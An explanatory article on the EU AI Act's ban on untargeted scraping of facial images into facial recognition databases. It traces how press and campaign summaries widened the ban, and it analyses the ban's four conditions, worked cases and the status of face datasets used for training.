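# The misreading that the EU AI Act bans all facial image datasets

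## What the ban says and how it came to be misread

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sorts uses of AI by risk, and its Article 5 bans the few that lawmakers judged unacceptable. Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that build or enlarge facial recognition databases by scraping faces from the internet or CCTV without targeting a particular person or group. Someone who knows the ban only from a news summary could easily conclude that it outlaws all facial image datasets, meaning organised collections of face pictures of any kind. But a staff directory or a set of portraits of paid volunteers does not fall under the ban merely because it contains faces.

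### The wording and its terms

*Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the article in full. The scraping ban is a single clause that prohibits "the placing on the market", "the putting into service for this specific purpose" and "the use" of certain AI systems. It applies only to systems that build or enlarge a facial recognition database by means of "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage".

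So the clause bans a kind of tool. It does not mention owning, keeping or publishing a collection of pictures, and most of the confusion described below starts when a writer treats it as a ban on a kind of data.

Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, for money or for free. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use or starting to use one's own system. Both acts mainly concern the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. Use concerns the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Both a company that sells a face-scraping tool and a customer that runs it can therefore break the law.

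For the remaining terms the clearest short account comes from the German regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, which follows the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5:

- A facial recognition database is a collection against which software can compare a new picture of a face to find likely matches. What sets it apart from other facial image datasets is that someone can search it by face.
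- Scraping is the automatic extraction of content from websites, social media or camera footage, usually by web crawlers or bots.
- Scraping is untargeted when the tool takes in whatever faces it comes across, as a vacuum cleaner takes in dust. Scraping limited to specific individuals, or to a group defined in advance, is targeted.
- CCTV footage includes recordings from cameras in places such as airports, streets and parks.

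The regulator also stresses that the conditions are cumulative, so the ban does not apply if any one of them is missing. Each qualifier in the ban is a condition, and a summary that omits even one qualifying adjective describes a wider ban than the EU enacted.

Lawmakers gave two grounds for the ban in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and help courts interpret them. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 43*, the banned practice strengthens people's "feeling of mass surveillance" and can seriously violate fundamental rights, among them privacy. Bundesnetzagentur says this kind of scraping takes away people's ability to remain anonymous. Both grounds fit a searchable index of strangers but apply poorly to a folder of volunteers' portraits, which is further reason to doubt that the ban covers such a folder.

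The standard example is Clearview AI, an American company that scraped an enormous number of face pictures from the internet, converted them into biometric codes and let clients submit camera footage to identify the people in it. The law firm Holla notes in its explanation of the ban that the people in the scraped pictures had not consented.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it can face the highest fines in the Act, which the online legal reference *Chapter II* gives as up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the maximum, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, though small firms have lower caps. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate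 material and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. The amendment raised the number of bans from eight to ten and left point (e) unchanged.

### Where the ban came from

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed banning some forms of facial recognition in public, as the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) recalls in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024). The Commission's draft did not ban building face databases by scraping. Members of the European Parliament added that ban two years later.

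In May 2023 two European Parliament committees adopted a draft negotiating position by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the Parliament's press release, *AI Act*, the members' changes to the list of bans included one on building facial recognition databases through "indiscriminate scraping of biometric data from social media or CCTV footage". The full Parliament endorsed its position on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. It then negotiated until December with the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments.

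The final clause is narrower than that May description because it covers "facial images" rather than "biometric data", which can also include fingerprints and voices. It is broader because it covers "the internet" rather than "social media", and because it applies to systems that expand an existing database as well as those that create a new one. It also replaces "indiscriminate" with "untargeted", which changes little. The May press release only paraphrased the draft, so it is hard to tell how far these differences reflect changes in the law rather than the press office's phrasing. Both versions centre on indiscriminate collection that results in a facial recognition database. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council approved it in May 2024. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

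### How the qualifiers fell away

The shortening began with the Council of the EU, one of the two institutions that had negotiated the law. On 9 December 2023, hours after the deal, the Council and the European Parliament both issued press releases. The Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* listed untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage "to create facial ...". The Council's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) listed "the untargeted scrapping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage" but omitted the purpose.

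The Council's spelling mistake is harmless, but omitting the database purpose changes what the sentence covers. Without that purpose, it covers anyone who collects faces in bulk from the web for any reason, including a researcher studying facial expressions who has no way to identify anyone. In the Council's defence, it was giving examples in a single sentence, and lawyers had not yet finished the legal text. But when the Council updated the release on 2 February 2024 to add the final compromise text, the spelling was right and the database purpose was still missing.

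Other organisations passed the sentence on. *Reached Council and Parliament agreement on AI Act including service access restrictions*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, repeats it with the misspelling intact, which leaves little doubt about where the wording came from. *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, from the digital rights group Access Now, also quotes it, with a "[sic]", and warns that nobody could judge the bans from a press release because the negotiators had not published the final wording. Access Now was worried about hidden loopholes, but the same caution applies to readers who took the short version for the whole rule and so thought the ban broader than it is.

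Journalists and campaigners then shortened the wording further, in different ways. In December 2023 the trade news site Biometric Update reported that the deal "makes online images off-limits for facial recognition databases". This keeps the purpose, building facial recognition databases, but drops "untargeted", so a search limited to photographs of one missing person would look illegal. It also omits CCTV, which makes the ban look narrower than it is.

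Four months later the same site went further. Biometric Update's *Rights groups criticize EU AI Act for inadequate protections against potential abuse* (April 2024) described the banned practice as "scraping the internet to build image databases", and credited that description to *MIT Technology Review*. The description omits "untargeted", "facial recognition" and any mention of faces. Read literally, it would cover image search engines and even a dataset of road signs scraped from the internet.

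EDRi knows the law well, but its May 2024 guide describes the ban too broadly. The executive summary says the Act would ban "all scraping of the internet to get facial images for biometric databases". "All" removes the limit set by "untargeted", and "biometric databases" is vaguer than "facial recognition databases". A later passage names the right kind of database, mentions CCTV and gives Clearview AI as the example, but it also omits "untargeted", so readers would not learn from it that the manner of scraping matters.

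The widest version of the misreading appeared when the ban took effect in February 2025. In *Europe’s AI Act starts to take effect*, an article for the news outlet GZERO, Nover wrote that companies in Europe "cannot legally use AI for facial recognition". This leaves out both the untargeted scraping and the database, and turns a ban on one way of building a database into a ban on a technology. Nover may have merged it with a separate ban in Article 5 on live facial recognition in public places, but that ban covers only law enforcement and has exceptions. Facial recognition as such remains legal under the Act. EDRi, a critic of the industry, explains that identifying people afterwards from recorded footage counts as "high-risk", which the Act permits subject to extra rules, and that the ban on live recognition does not cover uses such as unlocking a phone with one's face.

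A later misreading appeared in a summary of an analysis that quotes Article 5(1)(e) word for word. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, published the analysis in March 2026 and emphasised the relevant phrases. The following month the aggregator Agent Scout (2026) summarised it and told companies that run facial recognition services that they must now prove they acquired their training data lawfully, for instance through targeted collection or with consent. The clause does not mention training data or impose any such duty of proof. It is disputed whether the clause can apply to some training sets, the collections from which AI models learn, but Agent Scout presented a general obligation as settled law.

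None of these writers states that the EU has banned all facial image datasets, but a reader would reasonably infer it from what they wrote. Someone who has read that scraping faces, building image databases and using facial recognition are all illegal has good reason to assume, without checking, that a folder of face pictures is illegal too. It is not known how many people have drawn that conclusion.

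Apart from the missing CCTV footage, every omission makes the ban look broader. Carelessness may be enough to explain this, since removing a condition from a prohibition always widens it. The ban's usual name also contributes to the misreading. Bundesnetzagentur's overview table lists it as "Untargeted scraping of facial images", and Holla's heading shortens this to a ban on scraping of facial images. Both mention the scraping but not the database. The full conditions appear further down in each source, so neither misleads anyone who reads on, but headings circulate without the text beneath them.

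### How much weight the guidelines carry

For detail beyond the clause itself, lawyers and regulators turn to the guidelines that the European Commission published on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. The guidelines explain each ban in Article 5 with worked examples, and the Bundesnetzagentur's definitions come from them. The Commission calls them non-binding in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

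LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* pointed out in the month of publication that the Commission had approved the guidelines but not yet formally adopted them. They have been available in all the EU's official languages since 29 July 2025, and the Commission's page still listed no revised edition in June 2026. The Commission has since begun work on guidance for the two bans added that summer, but this guidance concerns sexual imagery, not face scraping. *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that a consultation on the draft is open until 8 January 2027.

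The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but Article 99(1) of the Act requires member states to take them into account in their rules on penalties and enforcement, and a national authority that departed from them would need a good reason. A company that follows them still has no guarantee that it is complying with the Act, because the Court could read the clause more broadly or more narrowly than the Commission does. The guidelines hardly matter in plain cases, since the clause itself clearly covers a tool like Clearview's and clearly does not cover the staff directory. They matter more in the cases between, where the outcome depends on the meaning of "untargeted" or "facial recognition database", which the Act does not define.

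## How to check a collection of faces against the ban

The ban applies to AI systems and what people do with them, so what a collection of faces contains does not make it legal or illegal under Article 5(1)(e). Checking a collection means asking how someone built it and whether anyone is still adding to it. Paragraphs 224 and 225 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) split the clause into four conditions, all of which must hold at once:

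1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database.
3. AI tools for untargeted scraping fill the database.
4. The images come from the internet or CCTV footage.

One "no" is enough to take a case outside the ban, though data protection law may still forbid it.

The guidelines exist in two versions because the February 2025 text had to be translated before it could be formally adopted, according to *AI Act in practice*, a report from the German technology news site heise online. *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a summary from BioDiritto at the University of Trento, dates the adoption to July 2025, so the July version is the one to cite. The tests for scraping seem to have stayed the same. BioDiritto's summary of the July version has the same "vacuum cleaner" test,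 treatment of targeted searches and limit to databases used for facial recognition. Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, lists the same four conditions in an overview that came out after the July release. In the February text, the scraping section covers paragraphs 222 to 238.

### Whether the Act applies at all

Being based outside the EU rarely exempts a provider from the Act. The Act applies if the provider offers its system in the EU or if someone there uses the system's output.

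The research exclusion matters most for face collections, and it has two parts. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system before it reaches the market or goes into service. A university team that scraped faces into a searchable database only to measure how often face search picks the wrong person would have a good claim to the first exemption. A company testing a prototype in its own lab could point to the second.

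Both exemptions are narrow. If the research leads to a system that someone sells or puts into service, the Act applies to that system. The pre-market exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission gives the example of a municipality that recruits volunteers and tests facial recognition on them in the streets during carnival. The exemption doesn't apply even though the volunteers agreed, so the municipality must follow the Act's rules for such systems or use one of the Act's special testing schemes. Even fully exempt researchers must comply with data protection law.

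The exemption applies to a system that serves only science, though people are likely to think it covers the institution that runs the system. If a university let a police force search its research database, the system would no longer serve only science.

A company would also struggle to pass off scraping as "development" or testing just because the product that will use the faces is unfinished. Suppose a firm scrapes 500 million faces a year before it launches its search engine. The guidelines do not discuss this case, but they count a system that a provider supplies for its own use as put into service. The scraper is already doing its intended job when it fills the database for the finished product.

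The remaining exclusions are narrower:

- **Personal use.** The Act spares individuals who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes, such as facial recognition at their own front door. It does not spare someone who regularly earns money from the activity.
- **National security.** The exclusion covers systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A product for both intelligence agencies and ordinary police falls under the Act.
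- **Open source.** Some free and open-source systems escape the Act, but BioDiritto notes that this does not extend to systems that fall under Article 5. Giving away a face scraper's code therefore does not avoid the ban.

### Condition 1: an AI system on the market or in use

This condition is easy to meet. Supply counts whether it is through online access, a download or a physical product. In-house use counts too, so a company that uses its own scraper meets the condition even if it never sold the scraper to anyone.

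Contracts offer little protection either. The European Commission reads "use" to include any misuse that amounts to a banned practice. In its example, an employer who uses software to infer workers' emotions breaches Article 5 even if the supplier's terms forbid that use. The same applies to a customer who turns a general AI crawler into an untargeted face scraper. An organisation that hires contractors to run the crawler is still responsible as the deployer.

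The ban is less likely to apply to the crawler's supplier, because paragraph 225 limits it to tools for untargeted scraping, not every scraper that could help to build a face database.

The most common mistake is to treat the dataset as the AI system. If someone used an AI scraper to fill a folder with pictures, the use of the scraper needs checking against the ban.

### Condition 2: a facial recognition database

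In paragraph 226 the European Commission describes a database as any collection organised for rapid search and retrieval by computer. A file of portraits sorted by surname fits that description but is not a facial recognition database, because nobody can search it by face.

The Commission's worked example shows how a collection becomes searchable by face. Software extracts the facial features from each picture, turns them into a mathematical representation and indexes the result. When a user uploads a new picture, the software converts it the same way and searches the index for a similar representation.

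A database used mainly for another purpose can still count as a facial recognition database. For example, a photo-sharing service that offers face search as a minor extra has one, because the guidelines require only that people can use the database for recognition. Temporary databases count too, so deleting the index every night does not change this, and neither does spreading it over several servers.

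But "can be used" is a loose test. Free software can turn an ordinary folder of portraits into a searchable index, so if that possibility were enough, almost every facial image dataset would meet the condition. The more sensible reading is that the database must already allow matching, or someone must be preparing it to. Under paragraph 234, the ban does not cover face databases that nobody uses to recognise people, which supports this reading. Still, "can be used" and "not used" are different tests, and the difference matters most for training sets.

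### Condition 3: AI tools for untargeted scraping

This condition requires the most judgement. Under the "vacuum cleaner" test, scraping is targeted only if the tool focuses on particular people. Other limits on a crawl do not make it targeted. Under paragraph 228, this includes obeying a website's robots.txt file, which lists pages that the site's owner wants crawlers to avoid.

The European Data Protection Board (2026), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, added a second source of confusion in July 2026 when it issued guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape*, the Board calls scraping targeted when it follows defined criteria, such as every address ending in a particular domain. A company that collected every face on French websites could call its crawl targeted in the Board's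 sense, but the crawl would still be untargeted under the scraping ban because the criterion selects web pages, not people.

Scraping is targeted under paragraph 229 if the operator instructs the tool to collect only the faces of specific individuals or a group defined in advance. The European Commission's examples are a search for one criminal and crawlers that collect pictures of trafficking victims from traffickers' posts advertising them. The operator of such a crawler may not know any victim's name beforehand, so a group can evidently qualify even if nobody can list its members.

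That makes it hard to tell how large a targeted group can be. The 720 members of the European Parliament are clearly a group defined in advance, but so, in a literal sense, are the residents of Spain. The guidelines set no maximum size. Instead, paragraph 230 has a rule against circumvention, under which a developer who builds a database step by step, selecting a different group each time, falls within the ban if the end result is functionally the same as an untargeted crawl. This rule covers someone who works through Europe country by country. It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who stops after Spain, although a crawl that collects every face it can find in a large country looks much more like untargeted scraping than a targeted search.

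Some systems combine targeted and untargeted searches. Software that looks for one suspect online has to examine many other people's faces, and that alone does not make the search untargeted. If the software also keeps those faces for future searches, it is collecting indiscriminately. Under paragraph 231, the ban then covers the untargeted part, even though the other part is targeted.

#### Reverse image search

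A reverse image search looks online for matches to a picture. In paragraph 233, the European Commission treats such a search for a person's face as targeted, and doubts whether the matches would form a database.

A service that lets users upload a picture can still fall under the ban. In the Commission's example, a company lets a user upload a picture and receive matches from a database of strangers' faces that it scraped beforehand. A service that answers quickly from a large stored index of faces probably built its index in advance too, and the next thing to check is how it did so. If it used an untargeted crawl, the crawl still counts as untargeted even when a user later searches for a specific person.

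#### A download script followed by a face detector

Paragraph 234 exempts scraping that involves no AI system. An ordinary script that follows links and saves every image needs no AI, but anyone who wants a face database must then pick out the faces, usually with an AI face detector. It is unsettled whether the script and the detector together count as AI scraping, and the answer may depend on how they are combined.

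If the script passes each picture to the detector and saves only those that contain a face, the condition almost certainly holds, because AI selects the pictures. Such a script closely resembles the European Commission's example of an "automated image scraper" that "detects images containing human faces".

Suppose the script downloads 10 million images of all kinds, and a month later the detector picks out the 1.5 million that show faces. The developer can argue that the scraping was over before any AI was involved. The guidelines give this argument some support, since they refer to "AI tools for untargeted scraping". But the Act refers to AI systems that create databases "through" untargeted scraping, which does not obviously require AI to do the downloading. Accepting the argument would also make the ban easy to avoid by splitting one job between two programs, and the Commission wants authorities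 to interpret untargeted scraping in a way that prevents circumvention.

The argument against the developer shouldn't extend to every later use of AI. Modern facial recognition generally relies on AI to compare faces, so the exemption for scraping without AI would then cover very little. The case for applying the ban is strongest when one developer plans the download and the detection as a single project, and a developer who relies on the exemption in that situation is taking a serious risk. The case is weaker when someone applies a detector years later to an archive that another person downloaded for a different reason.

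### Condition 4: images from the internet or CCTV

Most collections are easy to classify by source. Portraits that a photographer takes for the collection and scans of printed yearbooks come from neither the internet nor CCTV footage. The ban also covers only facial images, so an untargeted collection of voice samples falls outside it.

The European Commission says in paragraph 232 that people who post their own faces on social media have not thereby consented to appear in a facial recognition database. This contradicts some developers' belief that public pictures are free to use.

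The guidelines' examples of CCTV all come from places open to the public, but the Act does not limit the condition to such places. An office that used AI to extract every visitor's face from its lobby camera footage and add it to a searchable database could therefore meet all four conditions without using the internet.

### Databases built before the ban applied

Under paragraph 236, a facial recognition database that already existed on 2 February 2025 stays outside the ban as long as nobody enlarges it through AI-enabled untargeted scraping. The database and its use must still comply with data protection law. Under paragraph 237, identifying people by their biometric data is also subject to specific rules in the Act and other EU law, such as the Act's limits on live facial recognition by police.

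Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban on scraping has no exception for law enforcement, yet the ban may not cover police who match faces against an old scraped database. The think tank calls this a possible legal gap, although it expects the strict data protection rules for police to close much of it. It leaves open whether police in the EU may use a database built outside it.

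The Act's wording supports this reading, because software that only searches a finished database neither creates nor expands one. By the same logic, the gap may extend to newer databases. If a company illegally scrapes faces to build a database in 2026 and sells a copy to a buyer who only searches it, the company has broken the law, but it is hard to see which words of the clause apply to the buyer. A customer of a live service that keeps scraping faces more legal risk, because they arguably use a system that expands a database.

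An amendment to close the gap does not seem imminent. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the bans, identified one potential gap in Article 5, concerning AI-generated sexual imagery. It also noted that there was little practical experience with the bans, so its omission of old face databases is weak evidence that they pose no problem.

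### Six worked cases

The cases below use invented figures and assume that no exclusion applies. The sixth has two stages.

| Case | 1. AI system marketed, put into service or used | 2. Creating or expanding a facial recognition database | 3. AI tools for untargeted scraping | 4. Internet or CCTV | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A company's AI scraper collects 2 billion faces from social media, and 400 clients pay to search them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within the ban |
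| 2. Police use an AI crawler to find and keep 310 pictures of one robbery suspect | Yes | Yes, if software can match new faces against the pictures | No: one person is the target | Yes | Outside the ban |
| 3. A charity's AI crawler checks 12,000 traffickers' adverts and keeps 5,400 pictures of apparent victims to compare with missing-person photos | Yes | Yes | No: the target is a group defined in advance | Yes | Outside the ban |
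| 4. An employer photographs 850 consenting staff for doors that open by face recognition | Yes | Yes | No: nobody scrapes anything | No | Outside the ban |
| 5. An AI crawler collects 15 million faces from each of the 27 EU countries in turn, 405 million in all, for a face search engine | Yes | Yes | Yes: the result matches that of one untargeted crawl | Yes | Within the ban |
| 6a. A firm still searches 60 million faces that it scraped in 2022 but adds none | Only to search | No: the database is complete | Not since the ban began to apply | Yes | Outside the ban, according to the guidelines |
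| 6b. In 2026 the same firm adds 2 million faces with an untargeted AI crawler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within the ban |

The employer in case 4 has a facial recognition database in the full sense but does not breach the ban, so anyone who remembers the rule as a ban on face databases would get this case wrong.

The answer for case 3 is less certain than it appears in the table. Traffickers' adverts may also show people who are not victims, and the guidelines do not specify how many such faces a targeted search may collect. A charity that promptly deleted these faces would be in a much stronger position than one that kept them for possible later use.

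In case 6b, the new crawl clearly falls within the ban, but the status of the original 60 million faces is uncertain. Paragraph 236 covers only old databases that nobody has expanded in this way, so the firm can no longer rely on it for the database as a whole. But the firm scraped the original faces before the ban applied, and the guidelines do not address whether deleting the 2 million additions would let it rely on paragraph 236 again.

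## Face images collected to train or test AI models

Many people collect face images to train or test AI models and never intend to search the images. The European Commission's guidelines leave some training sets outside the scraping ban, but it is much less clear whether this exemption still applies when the model is meant to recognise faces.

### What the guidelines settle

Paragraph 234 exempts face databases that nobody uses to recognise people. The European Commission's example is a database for training or testing AI models "where the persons are not identified". Suppose a carmaker scrapes 300,000 faces to train a camera that detects when a driver's eyes close. The model has to learn what closed eyes look like, regardless of whose they are. Nobody can use the finished product to find a stranger's name from a picture, so the dataset does little to threaten the anonymity that the ban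 protects.

The Act itself has no exemption for training sets, so this one rests entirely on the Commission's non-binding reading of "facial recognition databases".

Under paragraph 235, a developer may harvest large numbers of faces from the internet to build a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, because such a system does not lead to the recognition of real people. The generator may still have to meet the Act's transparency rules.

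Generated faces can closely resemble real people in the generator's training data. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) examined nine synthetic face datasets for such resemblance. The usual test was unreliable, since it reported copying even from datasets that were not used to train the generator. A new measure, which accounts for how much real faces resemble one another, still found excessive similarity in three of the nine. That is a privacy concern, but it hardly affects the exemption, because a generated face that resembles a real person does not reveal who that person is, and the generator offers no way to look them up.

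### How a model learns to recognise faces

The hard case is a web-scraped dataset with identity labels, which are names or numbers that mark which pictures show the same person. Developers use such datasets to train face recognition models.

The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, 512 of them in one common design, which works like a position on a map. During training, software adjusts the model slightly whenever it places a picture too far from others with the same label or too close to pictures of someone else. After enough adjustments, pictures of one person cluster around a centre, further from pictures of other people. The model can then compare two new photographs by the distance between their positions.

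Training works best when the pictures of each person vary. In *CemiFace*, Sun, Patras and colleagues (2024) split a scraped dataset into five groups of about 100,000 pictures, according to how typical each picture was of its person, and trained a model on each group. Average accuracy was 89.5% for the most typical pictures, 82.4% for the least typical, and 91.8% for the best group, which was in between. A developer therefore wants many different pictures of the same person, with labels that link them, and the web is the cheapest place to find them.

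The labels do not have to be names. If 40 pictures carry the number 7312, the model can learn that they show one person without anyone knowing who that person is. The developer can also delete every picture after training, and the model will still be able to compare faces that were not in the training data. By contrast, a database for finding people can find someone only if their picture, or the numerical code made from it, is stored there at the time of the search. It also needs a name or a link to lead the user to that person.

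Testing does not require names either. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi et al., 2026) describes a standard test with 3,000 pairs of pictures of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. The model has to classify each pair as matching or not. The tester already knows the answers, so the test does not reveal anyone's identity.

### Purpose or capability

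Paragraph 234 seems to leave a set of face images collected to train or test AI models outside the ban, since nobody searches it to find out who someone is. But under paragraph 226, it is enough that a database *can* be used for facial recognition, and the Future of Privacy Forum repeats this test in its analysis.

A training set can easily meet that test. To look for copied faces, the 2026 leakage study converted the pictures in several real datasets into numerical codes and used search software to find the real face closest to each generated one. A face search engine does the same thing. The study's purpose was to measure resemblance rather than identify anyone, but its method would also have worked with a photograph of a stranger.

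Under the purpose reading, the ban covers a dataset only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to recognise the people in it. The best argument for this is that paragraph 234 would otherwise exempt almost nothing, because free software can make nearly any training set searchable by face. Paragraph 226 also fits this reading, since it does not require recognition to be a database's sole purpose. This suggests the Commission had in mind databases with several purposes, including recognition.

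Under the capability reading, a dataset's status depends on what it makes possible. Whoever scrapes the faces cannot control what later users do with copies, and a labelled set could be turned into a search engine with little further work. The best textual support for this reading is paragraph 235, which exempts image generators *because* they do not lead to the recognition of real people, whereas a face recognition model does. If every training set were exempt, the Commission would not have needed that reason. A set labelled with names may also fail the condition that people are "not identified", since it arguably identifies everyone in it.

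The purpose reading is more convincing because the clause bans systems that build databases, and a trained model is not a collection of faces that someone can search. Paragraph 235 explains why generators are harmless, but it does not imply that all other training is banned. Still, a developer who claims that a set is only for training needs facts to support this. Replacing names with numbers and deleting the links to the original web pages would help. A developer who kept the names, the links and a ready-made search index would have a much weaker case.

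A dataset's purpose can also change. If a company scraped faces for training in 2026 and opened the dataset to face searches in 2027, it would have a facial recognition database filled by its own scraping, and the original purpose would offer little protection. The case is harder to assess if the company sold the dataset and the buyer added the search function, because neither company would have both scraped the faces and built the facial recognition database. The guidelines do not cover this case.

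### What lawyers and researchers make of it

Two law firms have published summaries of the guidelines that suggest opposite conclusions. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025) places databases used "solely" for training or testing outside the ban, provided that the people in them are not identified. The firm added the word "solely", which is sensible because a dataset that is also used as a search database should not be exempt. But Freshfields does not distinguish between kinds of model, so its summary leaves unclear whether the exemption covers datasets for face recognition models.

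CMS's *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* includes, among its examples of banned conduct, AI companies that collect millions of social media photos without consent "to train facial recognition models". That example does not appear in the guidelines' section on the scraping ban. CMS lists the exemptions for voice samples and image generators but omits the one for training and testing, which might contradict its example. A reader who relied on CMS alone would mistake a disputed point for the Commission's position.

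The overview from Bundesnetzagentur is less explicit. Its example of the ban is a tool that indiscriminately extracts faces from social media to create "a facial database with several billion images", and does not mention recognition. Taken literally, that would include a training set, but the example is probably shorthand, because the regulator's list of conditions requires a facial recognition database.

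Face recognition researchers have also noticed the ban. *VariFace* (Yeung, Teramoto and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Sony, cites it and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a sign of "growing legal concern" about training on large scraped datasets, but does not state that the ban covers such datasets. Later papers are no more definite. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, writing in July 2026, point to the GDPR and an Illinois law on biometric data as constraints on the field. *Protecting Persona Biometric Data* (2025) calls for new rules requiring explicit consent before a person's face is used to train a face recognition model. It lists this separately from a ban on untargeted scraping, which suggests that its authors do not think a scraping ban alone would be enough.

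Sony's alternative is to train on generated faces. A recognition model trained on VariFace's synthetic pictures averaged 95.67% on five standard tests, about one percentage point better than a model trained on the scraped dataset CASIA-WebFace. But VariFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace. Yeung and colleagues write that developers should avoid scraped sets when training recognition models, and explain that they used one to compare their results with earlier work.

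This raises a problem for paragraph 235. The generator makes fictitious people, as the paragraph requires, but the pictures then train a model that recognises real people. The exemption probably still applies, since nobody searches the scraped faces at any stage, but the Commission's stated reason for it fits the generator much better than the whole process.

### Three datasets under both readings

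MS-Celeb-1M, WebFace260M and FFHQ are all older than the ban. If a company built the same datasets today with an AI scraper and could not rely on the Act's research exclusion, whether the ban applied would depend on how its wording is interpreted.

The figures for MS-Celeb-1M and WebFace260M come from *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), and those for FFHQ come from the 2026 leakage study.

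| Dataset | Size | Identity labels | Purpose reading | Capability reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | 10 million pictures of about 100,000 people | Yes | Outside the ban, though labels that are names would weaken the case | Within the ban if the scraping is untargeted |
| WebFace260M | 260 million pictures of about 4 million people | Yes | Outside the ban, with the same reservation | Within the ban if the scraping is untargeted |
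| FFHQ | 70,000 pictures, one per person | Not needed | Outside the ban | Within the ban if taken literally, despite paragraph 235 |

FFHQ is a problem for the capability reading. Software could index its 70,000 faces as easily as any others, yet developers commonly use it to train face generators, which paragraph 235 exempts. The most plausible explanation for the exemption is that nobody uses the set to recognise people, which amounts to the purpose reading.

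By October 2025, MS-Celeb-1M and WebFace260M were no longer available from their original authors. Borsukiewicz and colleagues warn that people often redistribute withdrawn datasets online, and they list MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.8 million images, as still available. The July 2026 benchmarking study tested 24 recognition models, only seven of which were trained entirely on synthetic faces. Scraped datasets are therefore still routinely used in the field, even when the official download is gone.

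#### Is a list of celebrities a target?

MS-Celeb-1M is a dataset of celebrity face images. A developer can build such a dataset by running an image search for each name on a long list of celebrities and using the name as the label. If that counts as targeted scraping, the dataset falls outside the ban on either reading.

In its favour, the list names specific individuals in advance, as the guidelines require of a targeted search. A crawl limited to those people is also far from indiscriminate, since even 4 million people are only about one in 2,000 of the world's population.

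On the other side, the developer has no interest in any particular person on the list. In the Commission's examples, the search is meant to find particular people, such as a criminal or trafficking victims. A developer who needs varied faces could equally use a different 100,000 celebrities, and picks famous people because the web has many pictures of them. A list of 4 million must also include many people whom hardly anyone would recognise in the street. Image searches also return pictures of the wrong people, so the crawl collects faces that were never on the list.

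Scraping faces from a list of 100,000 names probably counts as targeted if the developer removes strangers' faces. The argument is much weaker with 4 million names, because an authority could invoke the rule against circumvention and treat the list as a way of collecting as many faces as possible. Names help to show that the scraping was targeted, but they also make it harder to claim that the people in the set are "not identified".

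### General image models

Some models learn to recognise people even though nobody built them to do so. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned web images. Developers use it to train models that link pictures to text.

CommonPool's curators ran a face detector over the images so that the download software could blur every face it found. Hong and colleagues checked a random sample of 100,000 images with a second detector and inspected by hand 1,445 in which only the second detector had found a face. Of these, 854 showed real people. Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring misses faces in at least 100 million images across the whole dataset. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the record of where each face appears makes the faces easy to extract. Some captions name the person in the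 picture.

Hong and colleagues argue that large vision models can count as face recognition tools. Other researchers have shown that many such models can name or depict celebrities from their training data, though their developers didn't set out to teach them this. On Hong and colleagues' view, collecting the training images amounts to collecting biometric data for recognition, whatever the developer intended.

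The argument concerns privacy law in general, not the scraping ban, but it shows a weakness in the purpose reading. An ordinary recognition model compares faces and needs a separate database to name them. A model trained on captioned pictures may have learned names along with faces, so it can identify some people in its training set without a database.

Even so, a model that can name some celebrities is far from being a facial recognition database. A model that recognises a film star from thousands of captioned pictures may not recognise someone who appears once in the background of a wedding photo, and it does not store faces in a form that users can search. If the ban applied whenever a model could name some celebrities, it would cover nearly every large collection of captioned web images, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 234.

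LAION-5B, a similar collection of about 5 billion images, came with a tool that let anyone search it by text. Its creators presented the tool as a way for people to find and remove their own pictures, but Hong and colleagues warn that others could use it to gather personal information. A tool that accepted a photograph of a face and returned pictures of the same person would bring the dataset much closer to what the ban describes than a search by name does, because searching by name is not facial recognition.

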